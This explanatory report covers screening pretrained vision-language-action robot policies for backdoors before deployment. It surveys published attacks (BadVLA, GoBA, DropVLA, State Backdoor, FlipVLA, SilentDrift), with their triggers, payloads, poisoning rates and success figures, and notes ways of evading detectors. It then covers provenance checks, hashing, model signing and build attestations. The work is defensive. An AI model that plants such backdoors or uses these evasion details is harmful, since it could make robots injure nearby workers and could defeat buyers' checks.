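# Screening pretrained robot policies for backdoors before deployment

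## What is a backdoor in a robot policy, and who could put one there?

A robot policy is a neural network that takes a robot's sensor readings, usually with a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. Large policies are expensive to train, so robot makers and users increasingly download a pretrained one and adapt it to their own machine. The download, called a checkpoint, contains the network's saved weights, a configuration file, and often some processing code or statistics. Whoever downloads it can measure how well the robot performs with it, but cannot read several billion weights the way an engineer reads a program.

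A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is present. For a robot, the trigger could be an object on the table, a word in the instruction or a particular starting pose of the arm. The payload is what the robot then does, which may be anything from freezing in place to carrying out a different task. Without the trigger, the policy performs normally, so it will pass an acceptance test that doesn't include the trigger. In older texts, a backdoor is called a trojan. Screening is any examination of a checkpoint before deployment to determine whether it contains a backdoor.

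### From camera image to movement

Most of the large policies available are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a model that already handles images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, and many later projects have started from it, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In OpenVLA, an image encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors. A small projector network converts these into the input format of a language model, Llama 2, which processes them along with the instruction.

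A language model produces text tokens, which must be converted into numbers to control an arm. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening and closing. The developers divided the usual range of each number (from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data) into 256 equal bins and used the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary to represent them. The model predicts one token per number, and software converts the tokens back into a movement. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a UR5 arm, both point out that developers like representing actions as tokens because it lets them reuse the training infrastructure of language models.

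The other common form skips the tokens. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a model that takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles (the original OpenVLA uses a single image and no joint readings) and produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once, as continuous values. A separate block of 300 million weights, the action expert, does this by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. In training, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk with random noise and teach the network which direction leads from the noise back to the demonstration. In operation the policy starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps:

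A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o), with δ = 0.1

Here o is the observation, v is the network's output, and A(τ) is the half-finished chunk, which is complete at τ = 1.

A model can use both forms. The model in *π*0.6* (2025) learns from action tokens and flow matching in the same training run, but only its flow-matching expert produces the 50 Hz commands. *Rho* (2026) also uses a flow-matching expert and accepts robot states and actions of up to 32 dimensions. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent actions instead of noise.

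The form of a policy's output affects which screening methods can be used on it. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-ran published attacks on three VLAs, but two of the attacks could be run only on the models that output actions as binned tokens. Defensive tools are limited in the same way, since a method that inspects the probabilities of action tokens can't be used on a flow-matching head, which doesn't produce them.

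### How studies define and measure a backdoor

The commonest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. Li and colleagues write it as a training set with N clean examples and M altered ones, where an altered example pairs a triggered observation x_b with the attacker's action a_b. Training then minimises

−E_clean[log f(a_c | x_c)] − E_altered[log f(a_b | x_b)]

where f is the probability the policy gives to an action. The first term teaches the task and the second teaches the payload. Both are ordinary supervised learning, which is part of the difficulty: the policy acquires the backdoor in the same way as it acquires the skill of picking up a cup. The poisoning rate is M/(N + M), and Li and colleagues set it at 4%.

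Many of the measurements come from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 tabletop and household tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Backdoor studies mostly use four sets of ten tasks from it, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (or LIBERO-10), and count a task as done when the simulator detects that the objects are where the instruction specified.

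One complete run of a policy on a task is a rollout. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without a trigger in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate is, roughly, the share of triggered rollouts in which the payload occurs, but the studies compute it differently. For payloads that merely spoil the task, Li and colleagues take one minus the success rate. *BadVLA* (2025), which presents an early backdoor attack on VLAs, uses a comparison with an unattacked baseline model:

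attack success = min(1, (1 − S_trig / B_trig) × (S_clean / B_clean))

S stands for the backdoored model's success rate and B for the baseline's, with and without the trigger. On LIBERO-10, where the trigger was a block of pixels in the image, the baseline completed 96.7% of rollouts with or without it. The backdoored model completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it, which gives a score of 98.2%, compared with 100% under the simpler formula. The two formulas differ more for weaker policies. In a can-picking task in another simulator, a backdoored model that never succeeded with the trigger scored only 87.5%, because its success rate without the trigger had fallen from 80% to 70%. The simpler formula can instead score too high, since a policy with no backdoor that fails 30% of its rollouts would score 30%.

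Both formulas also count only failed tasks, so they don't distinguish an arm that stops suddenly from one that swings sideways. That difference matters when people are near the arm. Li and colleagues add a stricter count for targeted attacks, where an attack succeeds only if the arm carries out the specific sequence of actions the attacker chose.

### Failures, adversarial inputs and malicious code

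Robot policies often fail even when nobody has tampered with them. OpenVLA typically completed fewer than 90% of its test tasks. When its developers compressed the weights to 8 bits, success on one set of real-robot tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, which they attributed to the compressed model running too slowly for the controller. A firm that saw such a drop after installing a downloaded policy might well suspect tampering.

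Deliberate backdoors have been hard to tell from accidental flaws, even in controlled tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to test detectors. These were image, text, cybersecurity and game-playing models and some small simulated agents, not VLAs. Ordinary misclassifications persistently caused false alarms. The programme also found what it called natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns from its data by accident, such as linking cows with grass, and which an attacker can exploit like a planted backdoor. Nothing in the weights themselves shows whether a flaw was intended. The distinction hardly matters to a person standing next to the robot arm, but it matters to a firm deciding whether to distrust the supplier or just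 collect more data.

An adversarial input is an attack on a clean model. The attacker takes the finished policy, computes a small change to the image or wording that causes it to make an error, and presents that change without altering the weights, for instance as a printed patch in view of the camera. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it. Li and colleagues argue that this makes backdoors better suited to precise manipulation, since the model can learn a new action sequence. The two can look identical from the outside. Reese and colleagues note that a patch that reliably causes an error could be evidence of either, and that researchers have used adversarial perturbations as triggers.

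Malicious code in a checkpoint's files is a different problem because it attacks the computer that loads the model, regardless of what the camera sees. An architecture backdoor is a borderline case because it is in the definition of the network's layers (a doctored activation function, for example) and not in the weights.

### The path from training data to robot

A policy passes through many hands before it moves an arm, and each handover gives somebody an opening.

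| Step | Who could insert a backdoor | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Base vision-language model | Its maker, or someone who controls part of its web data | The training run, or a few of the web sources |
| Robot data | A contributor of demonstrations | Their own recordings |
| Pretraining | The training provider or an insider | The data, the loss function or the optimiser |
| Upload | The uploader, or an impostor with an altered copy | A finished checkpoint and an account |
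| Storage | Someone who edits finished weights | Write access to the host or to the firm's disks |
| Fine-tuning | A data contractor or a hired training service | The firm's demonstrations or its training job |
| Conversion | Whoever prepares the file for the robot | The conversion script or its output |

OpenVLA's makers released their own data, code and weights, but they built the model on two image encoders and a language model that have open weights and no public training data. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could tamper with such data. Large datasets are sometimes hosted across many web domains, and anyone who buys an expired one can serve altered content to the next person who trains on the dataset. They also cite an attack on image encoders in which the backdoor carried over to later uses of the encoder. It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive robot training,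 since OpenVLA's developers retrained the whole model, including the image encoders, and went through their robot data 27 times.

That robot data came from Open X-Embodiment, a community pool of more than 70 datasets and over 2 million recorded trajectories. *OpenVLA* describes filtering the pool down to 970,000 trajectories by camera position, type of arm and variety of scenes. None of these criteria was meant to detect tampering. A malicious contributor needs no access to the model, but can't control how much their data counts, because the trainer decides the weight of each dataset. OpenVLA's developers gave one late addition a weight of 10% and dropped it for the last third of training because the model was not learning it well.

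A training provider has much more control. The attacker in *BadVLA* can add training samples, change the loss function and steer the optimisation, but cannot change the architecture or access the deployed robot. *BadVLA* considers customers who outsource training because they cannot afford to do it themselves. This is plausible, since pretraining OpenVLA took two weeks on 64 data-centre GPUs. Because the provider can create the backdoor through the loss function, clean demonstrations do not prove that the weights are clean.

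An attacker who starts from a finished model doesn't need a pretraining budget. Developers can adapt OpenVLA to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single GPU by training 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning does, and adding a backdoor to a public checkpoint probably takes similar time and computing power. The attacker must then get people to use the altered copy. In a demonstration known as PoisonGPT, researchers used a near-identical name to lure users to a tampered language model. Reese and colleagues recount how researchers at the security firm Wiz gained access to public and private models already stored on Hugging Face, the main public model host, through weak isolation. An attacker with write access can change weights directly and needs no training data.

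Papers disagree about whether a backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning, and so about who could plant one that works. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) argues that BadVLA's attacker must control that fine-tuning, because clean demonstrations would otherwise quickly overwrite the backdoor. It instead plants a backdoor beforehand, in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. *BadVLA* claims that its backdoor withstands fine-tuning. If the objection is right, someone who uploads a pretrained policy has to work harder than a dishonest training contractor does. The contractor's job looks small, since a 4% poisoning rate would mean altering 12 of 300 demonstrations.

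The last step, conversion, is easy to forget. Compressing OpenVLA to 4 bits cuts its memory use from 16.8 to 7.0 gigabytes with no measured loss of success, so many users will do it. The robot then runs a converted file that nobody has examined.

None of this documents a real attack. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that malicious code had been found inside model files in the wild, but hidden triggers had not. They also wrote that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated campaign, though this is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work.

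### A firm with a downloaded policy

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer downloads an open 7-billion-parameter policy from a public host. It fine-tunes the policy on 300 demonstrations of its own packing task, compresses the result and runs it on a robot arm within reach of people working at the same bench. OpenVLA is a fair example of such a policy, though its developers used fewer demonstrations, 10 to 150, to adapt it to new tasks.

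The firm has the full weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it can look inside the network and compute gradients, which a customer of a closed online service cannot do. It knows where its own demonstrations came from. It can run thousands of rollouts in simulation without hurting anyone, and a smaller number on the arm itself.

A firm that downloads a pretrained policy usually lacks the original training data, so it cannot search that data for altered demonstrations. It also lacks a trusted clean copy to compare the weights against, since a second download from the same page would carry the same backdoor. And it does not know the trigger, or whether there is one. With a policy as open as OpenVLA, the firm could in principle train its own clean copy from the published data. That would take about 21,500 GPU-hours, and the copy would still be built on two image encoders and a language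 model whose training data the firm has never seen.

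## What have planted backdoors made robot policies do?

A firm that doesn't know the trigger needs some idea of what triggers and payloads look like. The published examples come from researchers who planted backdoors in their own copies of open policies. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the triggers into words, pixel patterns, physical objects and robot states. The payloads make a robot fail, carry out a different task, make a single wrong movement at a bad moment, or drift slowly off course.

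### The robot fails its task

The attack in *BadVLA* requires a dishonest training provider. The trigger can be a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick, and the payload is any kind of failure. The provider first trains the image-processing part of the network so that triggered pictures produce very different internal values from clean ones, while clean pictures produce nearly the same values as before. The provider then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations only. The policy fails when the trigger appears because the rest of the network was never trained on the internal values the trigger produces. The provider doesn't train the policy to make any particular wrong movement.

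Anyone who already has the trigger can easily measure the change. Before the attack, the policy's internal values for a clean picture and for the same picture with the trigger added had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. After the attack, the similarity was 0.21. The change is less obvious from watching the arm, which starts normally and then builds up errors until it misses the grasp. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while the robot runs, describes the same attack on a task with a tin of soup and some tomato sauce, where the arm moves away from both.

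On 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, the backdoored OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of rollouts without the trigger and 0% to 5% with it. The rates differ in steps of about 1.7 points, which is consistent with 60 rollouts for each set of ten tasks, so differences of a few points between triggers mean little. *BadVLA* also reports results for SpatialVLA, another open VLA, on three tasks in a different simulator. The backdoored model completed 70% of rollouts on each task without the trigger and none with it. These rates are all multiples of ten, so each may come from as few as ten rollouts.

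An attacker can aim for the same payload without taking part in the training. *FlipVLA* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the finished weights and changes a limited number of bits in them, without seeing the training data or retraining anything. A review of the data and the training run would therefore find nothing wrong. The trigger is an object unrelated to the task. The attacker also wants the policy to work normally when other irrelevant objects are in view, so a tester who scatters random items on the table should see no change.

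*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger instead of something in the scene. The pose is a small shift in the arm's joint angles, which a search procedure chose to be both effective and hard to notice. The attacker poisons 10% of the demonstrations and needs no knowledge of the model. Someone must later put the arm into that pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this while recalibrating it. When the arm starts from the pose, the policy fails by reversing the correct movement, with the sign of every action flipped. Guo and colleagues also tried random movements, but the policy learned these less reliably and lost more of its normal performance.

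Tests of this attack on a real robot used the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, and five tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They covered three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which were OpenVLA, π0 and the small, open SmolVLA, and two older imitation-learning policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy. The robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials with the trigger present, while its success rate without the trigger stayed within four percentage points of the unattacked policy's. For SmolVLA, which needs the least compute to run of the three VLAs, the attack success rate was 90% to 92% and the success rate without the trigger was 87% to 91%.

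The same team ran the BadVLA attack on the same arm, and it caused failure in only 54% to 76% of trials. They attributed the difference to lighting, viewpoint and background, which change how an object looks to the camera but not the joint sensor readings. That explanation makes sense, but it doesn't fit every model they used. The original OpenVLA has no joint input, so unless someone adds one, it can detect an unusual starting pose only through the camera.

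### The robot does something else

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack meant to make the robot pursue a goal the attacker chooses. The attacker only contributes demonstrations. In these, a human operator steers the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic-material label and put it on the right-hand side of the table, while the written instruction still asks for the original task. At the paper's 10% poisoning rate, the attacker adds five or six such recordings for every 50 normal ones.

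The researchers graded each triggered rollout by whether the arm touched nothing, touched the attacker's object without finishing the job, or finished it. π0 completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% of rollouts on average and OpenVLA in 58.4%. The paper's abstract gives only the π0 figure. The user's task failed 97.5% to 100% of the time for both models on every set of tasks, so a screener who records only success and failure would miss most of the difference between the models. The backdoor did not noticeably reduce either model's clean performance, and OpenVLA's improved by 1 to 5 points.

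Zhou and colleagues then varied the trigger, a packaged cookie, in tests on OpenVLA. Shrinking the cookie to a tenth of its length in each dimension made no real difference if the poisoned demonstrations also showed the small cookie. White packaging raised completion of the attacker's goal from 62% to 77%. Replacing the cookie with a knife, which is hard to grasp, lowered completion to 26%, although the arm often still reached for the knife.

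These backdoors were selective, which matters more for screening. With one exception, a policy trained to respond to a cookie of one size did not respond to the other sizes. A second cookie on the table reduced the attack's success by only 7 points, but a third one close to the original reduced it by up to 35. A tester who tried roughly the right object could therefore still see a normal rollout.

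Li and colleagues built a longer payload into their own attack, BackdoorVLA. The trigger is an object in view together with a made-up code word in the instruction. The payload is a sequence of actions taken at random from the same benchmark, so the backdoored robot does an ordinary job that nobody asked for. On average, the arm reproduced the chosen sequence in 75% of triggered rollouts with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens (the paper's introduction gives 43% for π0-fast). The rates varied widely across tasks. OpenVLA followed the attacker's sequence every time on the Object tasks and 19% of the time on LIBERO-10, where the tasks are longer and more varied.

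The code word worked best alone, reaching 86% on OpenVLA, compared with 75% when combined with the object and 50% for the object alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the trigger interfere with each other during training.

They also tried the combined trigger on a real Franka arm running π0-fast. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate, and the payload was to move a piece of fried chicken to the plate or into the rubbish can. The attack worked in 50% of trials, and the clean success rate was 60%. A policy that fails four normal trials in ten would probably not pass an acceptance test, so this is weaker evidence for a hidden threat than the simulated results.

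π0 is a flow-matching policy, and it's tempting to think that such policies are harder to attack. An, Luo and colleagues, in *FlowHijack*, argue that backdoors designed for policies with action tokens can't be applied directly to flow matching, and they present an attack on the vector field itself, the function v that guides noise towards an action. This may be true of attacks that manipulate token probabilities. GoBA, however, changed only the demonstrations and worked better on π0 than on OpenVLA. Poisoned data doesn't have to match the form of the output, because the victim's own training procedure converts it.

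### One wrong movement, or many tiny ones

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the payload in *DropVLA* as small as they could. It opens the gripper while the arm is carrying something. In simulation, the trigger is a red dot in the corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" in the instruction, or both. The dot appears once the object has left the table, and the attack counts as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of simulated time.

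The dot worked even at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.31%, at which only one or two of the 432 training demonstrations were altered. The gripper still opened in 98.7% of triggered rollouts, and without the trigger the policy succeeded about 99% as often as the unattacked one. For the manufacturer with 300 demonstrations of its packing task, a single bad recording would give a comparable poisoning rate, though the manufacturer's task and camera might well be harder to poison than the simulated ones.

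The word was less dependable. It worked every time at a 5% poisoning rate, but averaged 67% at 1.25% and 31% at 0.31%. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of their data, which may explain why they found words to be such good triggers. The three training runs varied so much (a standard deviation above 50 points) that the word must have worked almost every time in some and hardly ever in others. One clean result therefore doesn't show that a poisoned dataset is harmless, since a second training run on the same data could turn out differently.

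In *DropVLA*, changing the dot's shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it weakened the attack. With the dot at the centre of the image, the policy trained with the dot as its only trigger opened the gripper in only 0.5% of rollouts. *BadVLA*, by contrast, reports that position hardly matters. The results may differ because the attacks plant the trigger differently. In BadVLA, the provider directly alters the image-processing part of the policy, while the DropVLA policy was trained with the dot in only one place.

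The payload also carried over to tasks the policy had not trained on. A policy poisoned on the Spatial tasks opened its gripper in 96% of eligible rollouts on the Goal tasks. Opening the gripper is part of almost every job, so the attacker doesn't have to predict what the buyer will use the robot for. This may well be the most worrying payload for a packing arm that works next to people, because a dropped box can injure someone and whoever investigates will probably blame a poor grasp.

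Xu, Shang and colleagues, in *SilentDrift*, spread the deviation over many steps instead. Their attack relies on two common design choices, action chunks and actions expressed as changes in position. The robot executes a whole chunk without consulting a new camera image, so nothing corrects it along the way. If e_i is the error in step i, the arm's position after a chunk of K steps is off by

e_1 + e_2 + … + e_K

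An error of 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction, leaves the gripper 5 centimetres off target after 50 steps, though no single step looks wrong. The attack also makes the drift follow a smooth curve that begins and ends with zero velocity and acceleration, so a check for sudden jerks probably wouldn't catch it.

### What a screener would have to search

The table lists the attacks by trigger and payload. Results are from simulation unless the row lists a robot arm, and a dash marks a blank entry.

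| Trigger | Payload | Attack | Attacker needs | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | Failure | *BadVLA* | Control of training | 98% on OpenVLA, by its own formula | 95–97% |
| Image patch | Single wrong action | DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 99–100% on OpenVLA | 98–99% of the unattacked policy's |
| Object | Failure | *BadVLA* | Control of training | 96–98% on OpenVLA, by its own formula | 93–100% |
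| Object | Wrong goal | GoBA, Zhou and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 97% on π0, 58% on OpenVLA | 87–99% on π0, 59–93% on OpenVLA |
| Object | Single wrong action | DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 20% on a Franka arm | – |
| Object and word | Wrong goal | BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 48–75%; 50% on a Franka arm | 61–88%; 60% on the arm |
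| Word | Wrong goal | BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 55–86% | 61–92% |
| Word | Single wrong action | DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations | 31–100%, depending on poisoning rate | 99% of the unattacked policy's |
| Joint state | Failure | State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations and control of the starting pose | 90–98% on an SO-101 arm | 79–97% |
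| – | Gradual drift | *SilentDrift* | No access to the model | – | – |

Many screening methods search for a small image patch that makes the model misbehave. Such a search could in principle find the triggers in the first two rows, but it can't find a trigger in the joint readings, because changing the image doesn't change those readings. In a related test, Guo and colleagues compressed the camera images to half quality. The starting pose still caused failure in 86% of triggered trials, while normal performance dropped sharply. An image search would also miss a code word, and it might miss a physical object, because a flat patch in a fixed place is a poor model of an object the camera sees from changing angles.

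The joint state may be one of the easier places to look for a trigger, if a tester thinks to check it. A six-joint arm has six starting angles, each with a limited range, and a tester can vary them in simulation. The tester has no comparable list of all the objects that could appear on a table or all the phrases a user might type. Combined triggers make the search larger, though a tester may not need to find every part. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy on the dot and the word together, the dot alone still opened the gripper every time.

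A tester may also see a payload without recognising it. In GoBA the arm approaches an object, grasps it and carries it to a new place. *TMT* notes that each part of this movement is coherent and only the choice of object is wrong. A monitor that looks for unusual motion would find little to flag, so somebody has to compare what the arm did with the instruction. A dropped object or a near miss is even harder to identify as an attack, since clean policies produce both. The section on test runs covers how well run-time detectors handle these attacks.

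An honest user could also set off a backdoor by accident if the trigger is a common object, such as a mug, or a word people would naturally say to a robot, such as "carefully". An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would avoid such triggers, which suggests that a real attacker's triggers would be harder to set off by accident than the ones in these studies.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

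These are laboratory attacks, and almost all the strong results come from simulation. In LIBERO, the poisoned demonstrations and the test rollouts share the same simulated camera, lighting and furniture, so the trigger looks much the same in both. On a real Franka arm, with a physical cube as the trigger, Xu and colleagues got the gripper to open in only 20% of 200 trials. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image shifted as the arm and camera moved, and the simulated tests had already shown that the policy was sensitive to position. Guo and colleagues' high success rates show that a physical attack can work well, but they come from one team and one inexpensive model of arm.

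Most of the figures also come from researchers testing attacks they designed themselves, which they had every reason to tune well. BadVLA is the best-checked attack. Two other teams tested it for comparison with attacks of their own. Li and colleagues got failure rates close to 100% on three models in simulation, while Guo and colleagues got much lower rates on a real robot arm.

DropVLA has no independent check. Li and colleagues tested an attack called TabVLA, but that is an earlier title of DropVLA, and their paper shares six authors with DropVLA. Both papers report a 20% success rate over 200 trials with π0-fast, a Franka arm and a blue cube, so they probably describe the same experiment.

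Some of the attack success rates may not measure the attack's effect. Guo and colleagues define success as the robot failing its task when the trigger is present. On the Long tasks in LIBERO, they report an attack success rate of 45.7% for their backdoor in ACT. Without the trigger, the same policy completed 48.3% of rollouts, so by these figures it failed slightly more often without the trigger (51.7%) than with it. The result for Diffusion Policy has the same problem. Their real-arm results don't, because the unattacked policies completed at least 80% of those trials. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty and call for better measures.

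The evidence can also understate the threat, because an attack that fails in one paper may work with a better design. *BadVLA* reports that simple data poisoning doesn't work on VLAs. When a visual trigger was paired with random actions, the policy completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. From this result, a reader in the summer of 2025 could have concluded that only a training provider was dangerous. GoBA and DropVLA then succeeded with poisoned demonstrations alone, using consistent wrong actions instead of random ones.

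None of these studies documents a backdoor found in a robot policy in the wild, and the TrojAI review likewise reports no known cases in other kinds of model. However, there is little sign that anyone has screened public robot policies for backdoors on a large scale.

Poisoned robot data is publicly available, however. Zhou and colleagues released their demonstrations on Hugging Face as BadLIBERO so that others could reproduce the attack. Anyone who sees the name has fair warning, but someone could train on the demonstrations by accident if they were copied under another name or carelessly merged into a larger collection.

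A screener could also find a backdoor planted for a legitimate reason. Guo and colleagues propose their starting-pose trigger as a watermark for datasets. The owner hides it in the demonstrations, later puts a suspect robot into the secret pose, and checks whether it makes the planted movement. In their tests, the correct pose ranked first among the candidates 97% of the time. If dataset owners adopted this, a screen could correctly flag a policy whose supplier's only fault was training on someone else's data. The arm would still move the wrong way whenever it happened to start from that pose.

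## How can a buyer check where a policy came from and that nobody has changed it?

A buyer can catch an edited checkpoint or an impostor's copy by comparing the files with a record the publisher made earlier, without having to understand the weights. That record is part of the policy's provenance, the documented history of who made it and from which data, code and earlier models. Provenance helps much less if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned demonstrations, because the backdoor was already in the files when the publisher made the record.

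Reese and colleagues think it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They recommend provenance checks as one layer of defence, together with careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring of the running model.

### Listing the parts

The manufacturer's first job is to list what it has. Besides the weights and the configuration file, a checkpoint usually includes normalisation statistics and a processor, which prepares images and instructions for the network. It may also include an adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning. The list should also cover the training datasets, even though they aren't in the download.

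The download may also be missing some of the weights. GR00T is NVIDIA's family of open robot policies, and *GR00T N1.7* is the model card of a version that someone fine-tuned to flatten T-shirts. That checkpoint contains only the GR00T weights. The vision-language model it depends on, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, is in a separate repository that the configuration file names. If the manufacturer hashed and signed every file in such a download, the signature would cover that name but not the vision-language model's weights.

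The normalisation statistics are easy to overlook because they are only a few lines of text. In a policy like OpenVLA, they convert the network's output x, a number between −1 and 1, into a physical movement:

movement = q01 + (x + 1)/2 × (q99 − q01)

Here q01 and q99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the training data. If they are −2 and +2 centimetres, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 1 centimetre. Anyone who changes them to −4 and +4 doubles every movement along that axis without altering the weights. An acceptance test would probably reveal a change that large, but might miss one of a few per cent.

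### Fixing the version and comparing hashes

Hosts such as Hugging Face store a model in a repository that keeps its versions, called commits. Unless the user asks for a particular commit, the software downloads the latest. NVIDIA's published command for fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 includes the repository's name but no commit, so two engineers who run it a month apart could start from different weights.

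Each commit has a 40-character identifier, which the software computes from the files and the earlier history. Web pages often show only the first seven characters, but the manufacturer should record all 40. Seven characters allow only about 268 million identifiers, so an attacker could keep generating commits until one matches.

A pinned commit may not remain available. In April 2026, the page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* showed only one commit, because the publisher had merged all the earlier ones into it. This is routine and no reason for suspicion, but a buyer can no longer see whether the weights changed before that point, and someone who had pinned an earlier commit may be unable to download it again. The manufacturer should keep its own copy of whatever it tested.

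The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of every file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Commit identifiers use an older function, SHA-1, for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash, so computing SHA-256 as well is worthwhile.

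If the files' hashes match the publisher's list, the manufacturer has the files that the list describes. This check catches a damaged download or an edit on the manufacturer's own disks, but not tampering by an intruder who can write to the download host, because the intruder can replace the list along with the files.

### Verifying a signature

A digital signature deals with this problem by tying the list of hashes to a key that the host doesn't have. The publisher creates two related keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. Only the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

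In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced a common signature format for models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It treats a checkpoint with many files as one unit:

1. The publisher's software computes the hash h of every file.
2. It writes a manifest M, which lists each file's path p with its hash: M = (p₁, h₁), (p₂, h₂), … , (pₙ, hₙ).
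3. It signs the whole manifest with the private key: s = Sign(private key, M).
4. The publisher stores the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model, and the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The buyer's software checks s against M with the public key, recomputes every hash and compares the results with M.

Suppose an attacker flips a few bits in the third file of weights, as in the FlipVLA attack. The file's recomputed hash, h₃, no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker corrects h₃ in the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a new one without the private key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the page of the open-source tool that implements the format, both describe entries that pair a path with a hash. This pairing also lets the buyer detect a swap of two files, such as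 the normalisation statistics for two different arms.

The buyer still has to get the right public key. An attacker who replaces a model can also replace a key on the same web page, and the OpenSSF format accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create in any name. The buyer should therefore get the key or certificate through a separate channel, ideally straight from the publisher.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses login accounts instead of long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key, and a public log records the signature. To verify the model, the buyer has to enter the signer's expected identity and provider, as in the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild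 West of ML*.

A model card isn't a reliable source for that identity, because cards are easy to copy. NVIDIA's card for GR00T N1.7, which names NVIDIA as the developer, also appears on Hugging Face under somebody else's account. That copy may well be harmless, but a buyer who trusted the card alone couldn't tell it from an impostor's.

Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that can weaken the check by making the signing tool ignore files that are in the model's folder but missing from the manifest. This is convenient when a firm keeps its own notes there, but an attacker could add a file that the robot's software loads, and the signature would still verify. The manufacturer should leave the option off and keep its notes elsewhere.

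Publishers' signing practices vary. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format, according to its *Model Signature Verification*, and the catalogue marks which versions are signed. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the format, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. NVIDIA's commitment applies to NGC, but its fine-tuning command for GR00T uses a Hugging Face repository name, so a buyer who follows that command still has to check the downloaded copy for a signature.

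A valid signature shows who signed a policy's files and that nobody has changed them since. Maruseac and colleagues write that successful verification confirms a model as untampered and authentic, but this is true only of what happened after the signing. If a training provider planted a backdoor with the BadVLA method and then signed the policy, the signature would still verify. It would also verify if an honest laboratory signed a policy that it had unknowingly trained on a few poisoned demonstrations.

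### How somebody built the model

A buyer needs other documents to learn what happened before the model was signed. The developer ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes a model signature from a build attestation, which describes how the model was built, and from a bill of materials, which lists its components, training datasets and underlying models. The same signed format can hold all three.

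SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for build attestations. An attestation records the hash of the output, the inputs, the build instructions and the system that ran them. For a robot policy, these would be the finished weights, the base model and demonstrations, the training script and the training service. SLSA grades the attestation by how hard it is to forge:

| SLSA build level | What the buyer gets | What could still go wrong |
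|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of how the model was built | Anyone could have written or altered it |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the statement | Someone running a job on the service might interfere with it |
| 3 | The service also isolates jobs from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | The inputs or the training script may be malicious |

Even at level 3, nobody has certified that the data or the code is safe. A contractor could submit a training script whose loss function plants a backdoor, and the attestation would accurately record that script's hash. The record still helps, because an investigator can demand that exact script and read it. If the backdoor came from poisoned demonstrations instead, the investigator would have a list of datasets but would still have to find the bad recordings in them.

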